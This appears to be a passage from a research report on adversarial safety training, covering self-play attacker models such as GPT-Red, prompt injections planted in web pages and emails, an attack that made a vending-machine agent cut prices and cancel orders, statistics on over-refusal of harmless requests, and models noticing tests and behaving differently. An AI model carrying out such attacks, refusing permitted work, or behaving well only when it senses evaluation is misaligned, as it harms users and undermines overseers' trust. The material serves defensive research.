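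In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues treat such requirements as limits on the strategies each player may use, such as a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem still applies unchanged, but the proof relies on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, which this rule forbids. The proof would need a further assumption, such as that some permitted defender can respond safely to every prompt. That may be true, but it is an assumption about what the model can do and doesn't follow from the game.

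Training can also make a model refuse more often without making it refuse everything. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without the private reasoning step, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%.

### Does sharing one model weaken the attacks?

La Malfa and colleagues make a second objection, which concerns Self-RedTeam's use of the same parameters for both roles. When training adjusts those parameters to improve the defender, it also changes the attacker. For a small adjustment, the attacker's objective changes by approximately

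η⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩.

Here η is the size of the adjustment, and ∇J_A and ∇J_D are the directions in parameter space that would most improve the attacker and the defender, respectively. The angle brackets mean multiplying the corresponding entries and adding the results. If there were two parameters and the directions were (1, 2) and (1, −1), this would give 1 − 2 = −1, so an adjustment of size 0.1 in the defender's favour would lower the attacker's objective by about 0.1.

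La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two sets of updates conflict, so the model settles into a compromise in which its attacks put little pressure on its defence. The formula shows that the roles can interfere with each other, but the effect could be positive or negative. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether sharing parameters weakens the attacks.

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional parameters, so training one adapter leaves the other unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5 models this way, using the same seed source and judge as Self-RedTeam.

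They then tested the trained attackers on the original Qwen models and on the other method's defenders. Each test used 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Defender | Success rate, 3B models | Success rate, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapter | 6% | 6% |
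| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows support the claim that separate adapters produce stronger attackers, since both attackers faced the same model. The researchers also conclude from the last two rows that Self-RedTeam's defender is much more permissive, but part of that gap arises because it faced the stronger attacker. Against that attacker, Self-RedTeam's defender lowered the success rate from the original model's 35% to 17% at the smaller size and from 24% to 18% at the larger one. Against the weaker attacker, the separate-adapter defender lowered it from 18% to 6% and from 9% to 6%. The separate-adapter defender's reductions were proportionally larger, but the drop from 9% to 6% is a difference of only three requests.

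Stronger attackers did not consistently produce better defenders either. La Malfa and colleagues report seven measures of how well the models resist harmful requests. At 3 billion parameters, the separate-adapter defender did better than Self-RedTeam's on all seven. At 7 billion, each did better on three and they tied on one. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam's defender did better on five.

The two methods also differ in how much of the model they train. Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model, while the adapters add only a few percent to its parameters. Retraining a small model can damage its other abilities, and the 3-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model did lose accuracy on reasoning tests. That damage may partly explain its weaker defence.

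The stronger attacks were not necessarily more realistic. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the separate-adapter attacks averaged 233 tokens, compared with 59 for Self-RedTeam's. Some contained leftover phrases such as "revised prompt", which a real attacker probably wouldn't include. In some training runs, the adapters became unstable and the model produced only strings of exclamation marks.

### Other ways to set up the game

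A separate attacker can be a full model instead of an adapter. La Malfa and colleagues describe MAGIC, a 2026 system by Wen and colleagues, as separating the two roles but updating all of each one's parameters. This avoids the interference but takes more compute. Comparing MAGIC with Self-RedTeam would be a cleaner test of whether sharing parameters matters, since both methods train whole models.

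In their 2025 paper *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games*, Paulus and colleagues at Meta instead change the payoffs so that the game is not zero-sum. This lets a designer reward the defender for being helpful without rewarding the attacker for making it unhelpful.

Liu and colleagues keep the zero-sum game but add general chat training. They collected 30,000 examples of the original model answering harmless prompts, and trained the model to reproduce those answers alongside the self-play. The revised paper does not discuss La Malfa and colleagues' objections, but this training gives the model another incentive not to refuse everything.

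The chat training mainly restored general usefulness. Self-play alone reduced Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions, from 36.9% to 21.0%. With chat training, it was 38.1%. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak's test prompts was 27.2% with self-play alone and 37.2% with chat training added. Both rates were well below the original model's 74.2%, but self-play alone had achieved some of its protection by making the model worse at ordinary conversation.

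### GPT-Red and attacks that an outsider could make

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI built it mainly to find prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

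The researchers adapted ordinary tasks on which OpenAI already trains its models, rather than inventing new ones for the attacks. For instance, a defender might research a question on the web or prepare slides from a folder of files. At a chosen point, the system pauses the task and lets GPT-Red change one piece of material before the defender continues. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so it can't get the full reward by abandoning the task.

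GPT-Red may change only what an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of one web page, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. It can't change the user's instruction files or how the search tool works. When it replaces an image, the new one must preserve the information the defender needs, so that the task remains solvable.

Programs and language models check that each attack follows these rules. Some checks also limit its length or require it to match the format of the material it replaces. An invalid attack earns zero reward, even if it succeeds against the defender. In separate tasks where GPT-Red tries to obtain forbidden content through conversation, the checks also reject messages that don't resemble plausible user conversations.

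These rules address a weakness of the difficulty rewards in other self-play systems, which depend only on whether the solver succeeds. GPT-Red has to make the defender fail through a route a real attacker might have. But GPT-Red still has more information and access than most outsiders would. It is usually given the user's latest message, can test attacks on the defender, and is sometimes shown everything the defender did in response. It may therefore find attacks that an outsider would be unlikely to find.

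The validity checks also miss some flaws in the tasks. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguity in the defender's instructions or in how a program graded the defender's response. In one case, the instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the grader treated a reply in Chinese as a violation. A defender that fails such a test has not necessarily done anything unsafe. In this report's terms, the case is invalid because its difficulty comes from an unclear rule.

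### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained the attacker against a single defender, and its attacks often converged on a narrow class. Training against many defenders worked better, especially when each resisted different attacks. An attack that works on one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses.

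The researchers illustrated this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. Many did not transfer well. This shows that the attacker had learned to adapt, but it also means that a defender can gain resistance to attacks that worked only against one particular model.

In another experiment, an attacker trained against a fixed defender became better at beating that defender but worse at beating others. When both trained together, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender. In a related comparison, defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

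GPT-Red's attacks worked on systems outside its training. In one trial, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real system: lowering the price of an expensive item, ordering a new item and offering it cheaply, and cancelling another customer's order. This shows that the attacker can generalise, but not that a model trained on its attacks will withstand other attackers.

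### How GPT-5.6 performed on unfamiliar attacks

Wallace and colleagues held out several kinds of attack when training GPT-5.6. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the test where it did best.

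These results show transfer to stronger attacks and new kinds of task, but GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. It also wrote them in another test, in which the researchers recreated the scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition and let GPT-Red adapt its attacks to each model. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. Since GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, this result measures how well it resists its training partner in unfamiliar scenarios.

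The researchers also replayed attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. One attack was initially recorded as a success, but a human check found that this was a grading error. This is evidence of transfer to human attackers, but the participants wrote their attacks for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The attacks may also have been an easier test, since GPT-Red had found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than the participants had.

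Some comparisons between models are weak evidence of how much GPT-Red contributed. GPT-5.1 resisted one category of GPT-Red's attacks 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9% of the time, but the two models differ in much more than their training on these attacks. The tests also include a category built from the ambiguous cases described above, where GPT-5.6 may score higher partly because it has learned how the grader interprets unclear rules.

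OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender and ran the tests itself. The paper says the evaluations also covered over-refusal, but it doesn't report a rate. Without one, readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6 became more likely to ignore legitimate instructions or refuse harmless requests.

### Which tests show transfer?

Liu and colleagues' tests with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming provide the strongest evidence that self-play makes a model more robust to attackers other than its training partner. None of these methods was used in training, and all of them could adapt to the finished model. However, Liu and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals, so they can't rule out that training on a fixed set of prompts would have given the same protection.

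The next table makes that comparison using their other benchmarks. It shows attack success rates after training on fixed prompts and after self-play, both with general chat training included. WildJailbreak's test prompts come from the same collection as the seeds. DAN contains jailbreak prompts gathered from real use, and HarmBench's adversarial set contains attacks produced by many methods, mostly against other models.

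| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed / self-play | DAN, fixed / self-play | HarmBench, fixed / self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 19.3% / 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 15.9% / 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 8.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 13.7% / 14.4% |

Self-play had a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, whose prompts are the most closely related to its training seeds. It had no advantage on DAN for any of the four models, and the results on HarmBench were mixed. Both kinds of training improved on the original models, so the defences transferred, but most of that transfer apparently didn't require an attacker that learned.

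The chat training may have hidden some of self-play's benefit. Without it, self-play protected models better than training on fixed prompts did, on HarmBench for all four models and on DAN for the three Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-14B, DAN attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time after self-play and 12.2% after training on fixed prompts. A developer might therefore get better protection from self-play but lose much of that advantage when restoring the model's ability to hold ordinary conversations.

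The measured gains also differ between research groups. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam reduced Qwen2.5-14B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 37.2%. La Malfa and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method, measured a fall from 84.5% to 66.1%. The original model's scores differ too, so the two groups probably used different test settings, and both results may be correct.

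The clearest evidence that GPT-5.6's robustness transfers beyond GPT-Red comes from replayed human attacks, which could not adapt to the model's responses. GPT-Red was an adaptive attacker, but it had also supplied the training attacks. A stronger test would give people, or another developer's attacking model, repeated access to GPT-5.6 and time to revise their attacks. It would also measure how often GPT-5.6 fails to complete harmless tasks.

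## Why does training on constructed attacks cause refusals of harmless requests?

Training on attacks alone never penalises a refusal, so a defender that refuses everything can be at equilibrium in the simplified self-play game. The model can also do well by refusing any prompt with a feature that the attacks share. Many jailbreaks share a style, asking the model to play a character or imagine a world without rules and putting the harmful request inside that scenario.

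A model trained to refuse when asked to play a burglar and explain how to disable a particular alarm may also refuse to play a burglar greeting guests at a murder-mystery dinner. If role play appears in training only with harmful requests, the rule "refuse role play" fits the data as well as the rule "refuse to help burglars". It may also be easier to learn, because the role play is obvious from the first line while the harmful part may be a single clause. The data favours the second rule only once it includes harmless role-play prompts like the dinner one. Feng and colleagues' guard models apparently learned a similar shortcut when they treated replies containing an apology as safe.

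### Why balanced data can still cause too many refusals

Adding harmless role play to the training data gives the model a reason to consider more than the framing, but the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts also matters. To use invented numbers, suppose an instruction never to break character is ten times as likely in a harmful role-play prompt as in a harmless one. If half of all role-play prompts are harmful, the instruction raises the odds of harm from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If only 2% are harmful, it raises the odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of 20/118, or 17%.

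A developer who trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless role-play prompts therefore teaches the model that the instruction usually signals a harmful request. Refusing every prompt that contains it would be right 91% of the time in training. But if 2% of users' role-play prompts are harmful, 83% of the refusals they receive under the same rule would be mistakes. Harmful prompts are over-represented in training, like the icy roads in the self-driving example.

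To correct for the difference, the model would have to divide its estimated odds that a prompt is harmful by 49. A prompt with a 98% probability of harm by the standards of the training data would then have an even chance of being harmful in use. Developers can make this correction fairly easily for a separate classifier by raising the score at which it blocks a request. A chatbot writes an answer or a refusal instead of outputting a score, so there is usually no threshold to adjust.

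The proportions matter much less when the text makes the intent clear. If the instruction were 1,000 times likelier in harmful prompts, the probability of harm would be 99.9% in the balanced data and still 95% in use. Developers may also want a model to refuse when the probability of harm is only 17%, if the possible harm is severe enough, so refusing a harmless request isn't always a training error.

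Recent models still have trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones with alarming wording. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested models on newly generated harmful prompts and on harmless questions that sound alarming. Gemini 3 answered all the harmless questions but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful prompts. Qwen3.5-27B responded safely to 99.1% of the harmful prompts but answered only 83.9% of the harmless questions. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of prompt share so many surface features that current training objectives cannot separate them.

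That conclusion seems too strong, since Claude 4.5 gave 93.2% safe responses and answered 96.8% of the harmless questions. Deniz and colleagues also favoured questions that models disagreed on, so these rates don't show how often the models refuse ordinary requests.

### Training with and without harmless lookalikes

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how many refusals adversarial training causes and how many of those refusals harmless lookalike prompts can prevent. They had two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts 64 times. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, the synthetic collection that also supplied Self-RedTeam's seeds. Three guard models decided by majority vote whether each response was harmful. A prompt's hardness for a model was the share of that model's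 responses judged harmful.

The researchers dropped prompts that never succeeded, because the model had nothing to correct, and the few that always succeeded, because there was no safe response to imitate. This left 2,388 prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses and trained copies of each model on five sets:

- Hard contained the hardest half of the prompts.
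- Random contained a random half.
- Control contained the same number of ordinary harmless prompts.
- Hard-Mixed alternated the Hard prompts one for one with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.
- Random-Mixed alternated the Random prompts with the same harmless ones.

The table shows the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts and on plain harmless prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix.

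| Model and training set | Attack success rate | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| 8B, Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| 8B, Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B, Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
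| 3B, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, Control | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 3B, Hard | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, Random | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B, Hard-Mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B, Random-Mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training only on attacks made almost all attacks fail, but the models then refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks and between 32% and 55% of plain harmless prompts. Training on the Control set increased refusals much less, which suggests that the adversarial prompts, rather than fine-tuning in general, were the cause. Fine-tuning did contribute to the smaller model's resistance to attacks, however, since the attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on ordinary harmless prompts alone.

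Compared with training on attacks alone, adding the harmless lookalikes prevented many of the refusals but allowed somewhat more attacks to succeed. Neither approach was better on both measures, so the results don't support Gupta and colleagues' description of adding the lookalikes as a strictly better trade-off. The choice depends on how much a developer minds each kind of error.

### Why the hardest prompts left more refusals

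With harmless prompts mixed in, training on the hardest half lowered attack success by about three percentage points more than training on a random half. Models trained on the hardest half also refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks more often, by 19 points for the larger model and 14 for the smaller one. Refusals of plain harmless prompts did not differ consistently between the two sets.

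Gupta and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training on the hardest prompts makes a model more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions. Another possible explanation is that harmful prompts are hard partly because their purpose is well disguised, so the hardest half would be the most similar to harmless role play.

The value of the extra protection depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 2% of jailbreak-shaped prompts are harmful, as in the invented example, and the larger model's test results hold in use. Out of 1,000 such prompts, 20 would be attacks and 980 would be harmless. After training on the Random-Mixed set, the model would let through 1.6 attacks on average and refuse 294 harmless prompts. After training on the Hard-Mixed set, it would let through 1.0 and refuse 480. The model would refuse about 330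 more harmless prompts for each additional attack it stopped. That might be worthwhile for instructions to build a weapon, but probably not for rude jokes.

Judging errors may also make the Random set less useful. The guard models judged that many of the easier prompts succeeded in only one of 64 attempts. If the majority verdict wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, about 6% of prompts that never succeeded would still be flagged at least once in 64 attempts and enter the training data as rare successes. The Hard set avoids most of these prompts because its minimum for the larger model is about six harmful responses out of 64.

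The harmless half also has a selection problem. The larger model answered each harmless prompt four times, and the researchers kept the prompt only if at least one response was not a refusal, because they needed a helpful response for the model to imitate. This filter removed about 9% of the prompts. The model refused these most reliably, so training never corrected its worst cases of over-refusal.

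### Are WildJailbreak's harmless prompts real?

Language models, rather than real users, wrote the harmless prompts in the mixed sets. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, GPT-4 first wrote safe prompts to follow a set of policy terms. GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B then rewrote them using jailbreak tactics that the researchers had found in real use.

To reduce over-refusal, WildJailbreak includes prompts that put a safe request inside a suspicious framing. But people who use role play for harmless purposes may write quite differently. Someone running a fantasy game, for instance, has no reason to use a tactic developed to get around a safety rule. A model can't learn from these examples how often real users combine suspicious framings with safe requests, or which harmless framings they prefer.

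Gupta and colleagues trained and tested on harmless prompts from the same collection, WildJailbreak, so some of the improvement after mixing could come from familiarity with its style. Mixing also reduced the larger model's refusals of harmless prompts with adversarial framing from another collection, WildGuardMix. Refusals fell from 80.4% to 51.2% with the hardest half and from 74.3% to 39.8% with the random half. The benefit therefore isn't limited to WildJailbreak, although several of the same researchers worked on both collections.

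### How often do safety classifiers refuse real traffic?

Anthropic has measured refusals on real traffic for several versions of a safeguard trained mainly on synthetic data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that guard a chatbot. One checks the user's messages, and the other checks the chatbot's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

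The "constitution" is a list of harmful and harmless categories written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and replies for each category. Models then translate and paraphrase these examples or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers also added harmless text collected from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

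The first version of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first when designing them and choosing thresholds. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that would obtain detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. This result shows that the classifiers were hard to evade, but few people would use a chatbot that refused almost half of their requests.

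Later versions refused far less. The table shows the rates on production traffic.

| System | Target | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | About 44% |
| Improved classifiers, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Last-generation design, reported in 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.073% |
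| Production system, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.050% |

These versions differ in their targets, underlying models and thresholds, so no single change explains the decline. For the 2025 improvements, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless categories, recalibrated the thresholds and generated more varied training data. The chemical-weapons version blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the chatbot's own safety training blocked 14%. Lowering refusals therefore didn't require giving up most of the protection.

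### What the harmless categories added

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without synthetic examples of the harmless categories, keeping the fixed pool of ordinary harmless text in both versions. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%. Data meant to prevent refusals also improved robustness because the researchers chose thresholds that limited the refusal of harmless text. If a classifier gives chemistry homework nearly the same score as a weapons request, the developer has to set a high threshold to let the homework through, and more attacks then get through as well.

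The classifiers also got worse when any one of three groups of examples was removed: harmless chemistry, harmless requests about other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. A chemical-weapons classifier isn't supposed to block a plan for a bank robbery, but without the third group it could learn to detect a generally criminal tone instead of requests about chemical weapons.

Generated examples can be wrongly labeled harmless. For the chemical-weapons version of the classifier, the researchers left out examples from automated red teaming, in which a model invents new attacks, because in preliminary tests the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to the harmful categories. Training on them would have taught the classifier to allow some of what it was meant to block.

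The refusal rate can also be much higher for particular users even when the average is low. In a sample of harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% that the chatbot would have answered, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the smaller ones lacked the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

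### From 0.38% to 0.05%

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the request. This helps against attacks that use coded language. For example, a reply about "winter's breath" can look like a poem unless the classifier also sees that the user set up the phrase as a riddle for a chemical.

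The production system works in two stages. The first is a probe, a classifier that takes very little compute because it uses the chatbot's own internal calculations. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, while the complete system flagged only 0.05%. The complete system would therefore have refused fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe flagged, whereas a system that relied on the probe alone would have refused all of them.

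Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None found a way to make it answer all eight test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. The 0.05% refusal rate includes any real attacks that the system caught, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower. But Cunningham and colleagues don't give a separate rate for chemists or biologists, whose requests are probably much more likely to be refused.

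Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% was not due to the new design, because the researchers' version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Their single combined classifier refused 0.038%, slightly less than the final system. The final design's main advantages over these alternatives were that it was harder to attack and needed much less compute to run.

Real conversations also contributed to these results, because both teams used WildChat to set thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues aimed to refuse 0.1% of it. This is similar to the correction in the invented example. The classifiers learn to rank requests from data in which harmful ones are common, and developers then use real conversations to choose the score that triggers a refusal. The narrow target also helps, since most people never ask about anything close to nerve agents. Cunningham and colleagues still expect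 that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Generating harmless prompts that models refuse

Another approach is to generate harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and train the chatbot to answer them. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) created 16,000 such prompts in 44 safety-related categories. They extracted people, places, objects and ideas from existing toxic prompts. A generator model then used these to write questions that sounded dangerous but had a harmless purpose, and a discriminator model judged whether each question was actually unsafe.

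The generator used the discriminator's feedback to revise its question so that it would seem more dangerous but remain harmless. The system kept a question only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it and a third model, the orchestrator, judged it harmless. This is a kind of adversarial training in reverse, because the generator succeeds when a model wrongly refuses.

This process addresses a somewhat different weakness from the one in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Their harmless prompts were framed like jailbreaks, while those in *FalseReject* are mostly about subjects that sound dangerous. A model that learned to answer questions about such subjects might still refuse an innocent murder-mystery game.

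A fixed group of models refused 40.5% of the prompts on average, compared with 12.1% of the human-written prompts in XSTest. But Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that some model had refused, which partly explains the high rate. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often users of those models are refused.

The selection can also admit prompts that deserve caution. If a model refuses a question because it is ambiguous, and the orchestrator overlooks the danger, the question enters the data as harmless. People checked the 1,100 test prompts and kept those they judged safe to answer in a suitable context, but the system relied on the models to check the 15,000 training prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a strong model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different instructions, for the generator, discriminator and orchestrator. Using one model for all three may give them the same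 blind spots.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself complied with fewer than half of the test prompts. It may therefore correctly classify a question as harmless when asked to judge it, yet still refuse to answer it. That would be consistent with a tendency to refuse certain wording rather than a failure to identify what the user wants.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on generated answers that all acknowledge both safe and unsafe readings of the question, answer the safe reading in detail, explain the possible risks, and close with a note of caution. They report that this training substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without harming safety or general ability. The pattern suits ambiguous questions, but a model that learned it too broadly could start attaching warnings to ordinary ones. The refusal rate wouldn't detect that problem, because the model would still be answering.

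### Training on safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's earlier safety training, which it has since changed, rewarded a model based on whether it correctly complied with or refused a request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how a model trained this way could depend too much on wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a material used in fireworks. It answered fully when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, even though the information requested was the same.

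Safe-completion training, the newer method, gives each response two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, measures how well the response follows OpenAI's content policy, and the helpfulness score, h, measures how much it helps the user. The reward is their product, h × s. A response can count as helpful either by fulfilling the request or by clearly explaining the refusal and offering useful alternatives.

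Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general description of common methods might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. Precise instructions for defeating a particular lock might score 0 for safety, so the reward would be 0 however helpful they were. The general description earns the highest reward, and the model can give it without determining whether the user is a thief or a worried car owner.

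The same formula favours answering harmless role play. A complete, safe reply to the murder-mystery prompt could earn close to 1, while a refusal would earn much less. But the scoring model takes both the prompt and the response as input. If it misclassified the burglar's role as a real criminal request, it could give the harmless reply a low safety score, and a polite refusal could then earn more. OpenAI's policy still requires a refusal when the user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

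Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods using two models that differed only in their safety training. They tested both models on about 9,000 real, anonymised ChatGPT prompts about sensitive subjects. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into harmless, malicious and dual-use, meaning that they could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on the others.

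Human reviewers also compared the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the other response more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. GPT-5, which used safe-completion training, had a similar advantage over o3, but those models differed in many other ways.

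These results come from real requests, so they are more informative about use than tests on generated prompts, but they are less informative about ordinary over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, and only for safe responses. The gain was small on clearly harmless prompts and largest, at more than one point, on malicious prompts, where the model replaced flat refusals with warnings and safer alternatives. GPT-5 gave that kind of reply to the more innocent version of the fireworks question, declining to provide the figures and suggesting the manufacturer's data instead. A licensed technician would still have been refused, though more helpfully.

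## Can a model learn to behave well only on cases that look constructed?

A model that refuses harmless role play has learned to react to a surface feature that its training attacks shared. The same kind of shortcut could cause the opposite error. Suppose every inbox in a developer's safety training belongs to an invented company and holds five messages, with an opportunity for fraud obvious by the second. A model could score perfectly by being careful whenever an inbox looks like that. It might be less careful in a real inbox, where the same opportunity is buried among 4,000 messages about parking and invoices.

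*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In use, only half of the layouts have guardrails, though the lava is just as deadly. An agent that had learned to follow the guardrails would pass every test. If it then fell in on 40% of the layouts without guardrails, it would fail 20% of the time in use, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal this flaw.

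The agent doesn't need to know that anyone is testing it. A language model might also behave better because it recognises that a case is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Either way, the good behaviour would depend on features that real cases lack.

This hypothesis makes three claims: models can tell constructed cases from real ones, they behave differently when they do, and training on constructed cases causes the difference. Researchers have direct evidence that models can often recognise tests and that recognising them changes how some models behave, but only indirect evidence that training on constructed cases is the cause.

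### Can models tell tests from real use?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same set of transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure a model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. Each model's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.

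Some of that success may come from incidental differences. The tests were mostly short questions and the real transcripts included many coding sessions, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the type of task. Writing style also mattered. When six models judged real sessions produced by all six, every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model produced a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. If one model writes all of a developer's hard cases, another model could likewise learn to recognise them by their style.

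Whether a case looks like a test also depends on the question, so the same case can look like both a real task and a test. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about the motive for the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the interaction came from.

A model may recognise more when asked directly than it notices unprompted. But models also seem to represent the difference between tests and deployment internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes of models' internal calculations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The best probe for each of six models had an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

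Models sometimes write, without prompting, that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives an example in which a simulated user repeatedly states a strong political opinion, then drops it at the first sign of disagreement. The model replies that people don't change their minds that way, so this is probably a test. Refusals or remarks of this kind appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor, a model that invents scenarios to test another model's behaviour.

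The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of its outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the model to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it was apparently more inclined to mention tests but no better at recognizing them.

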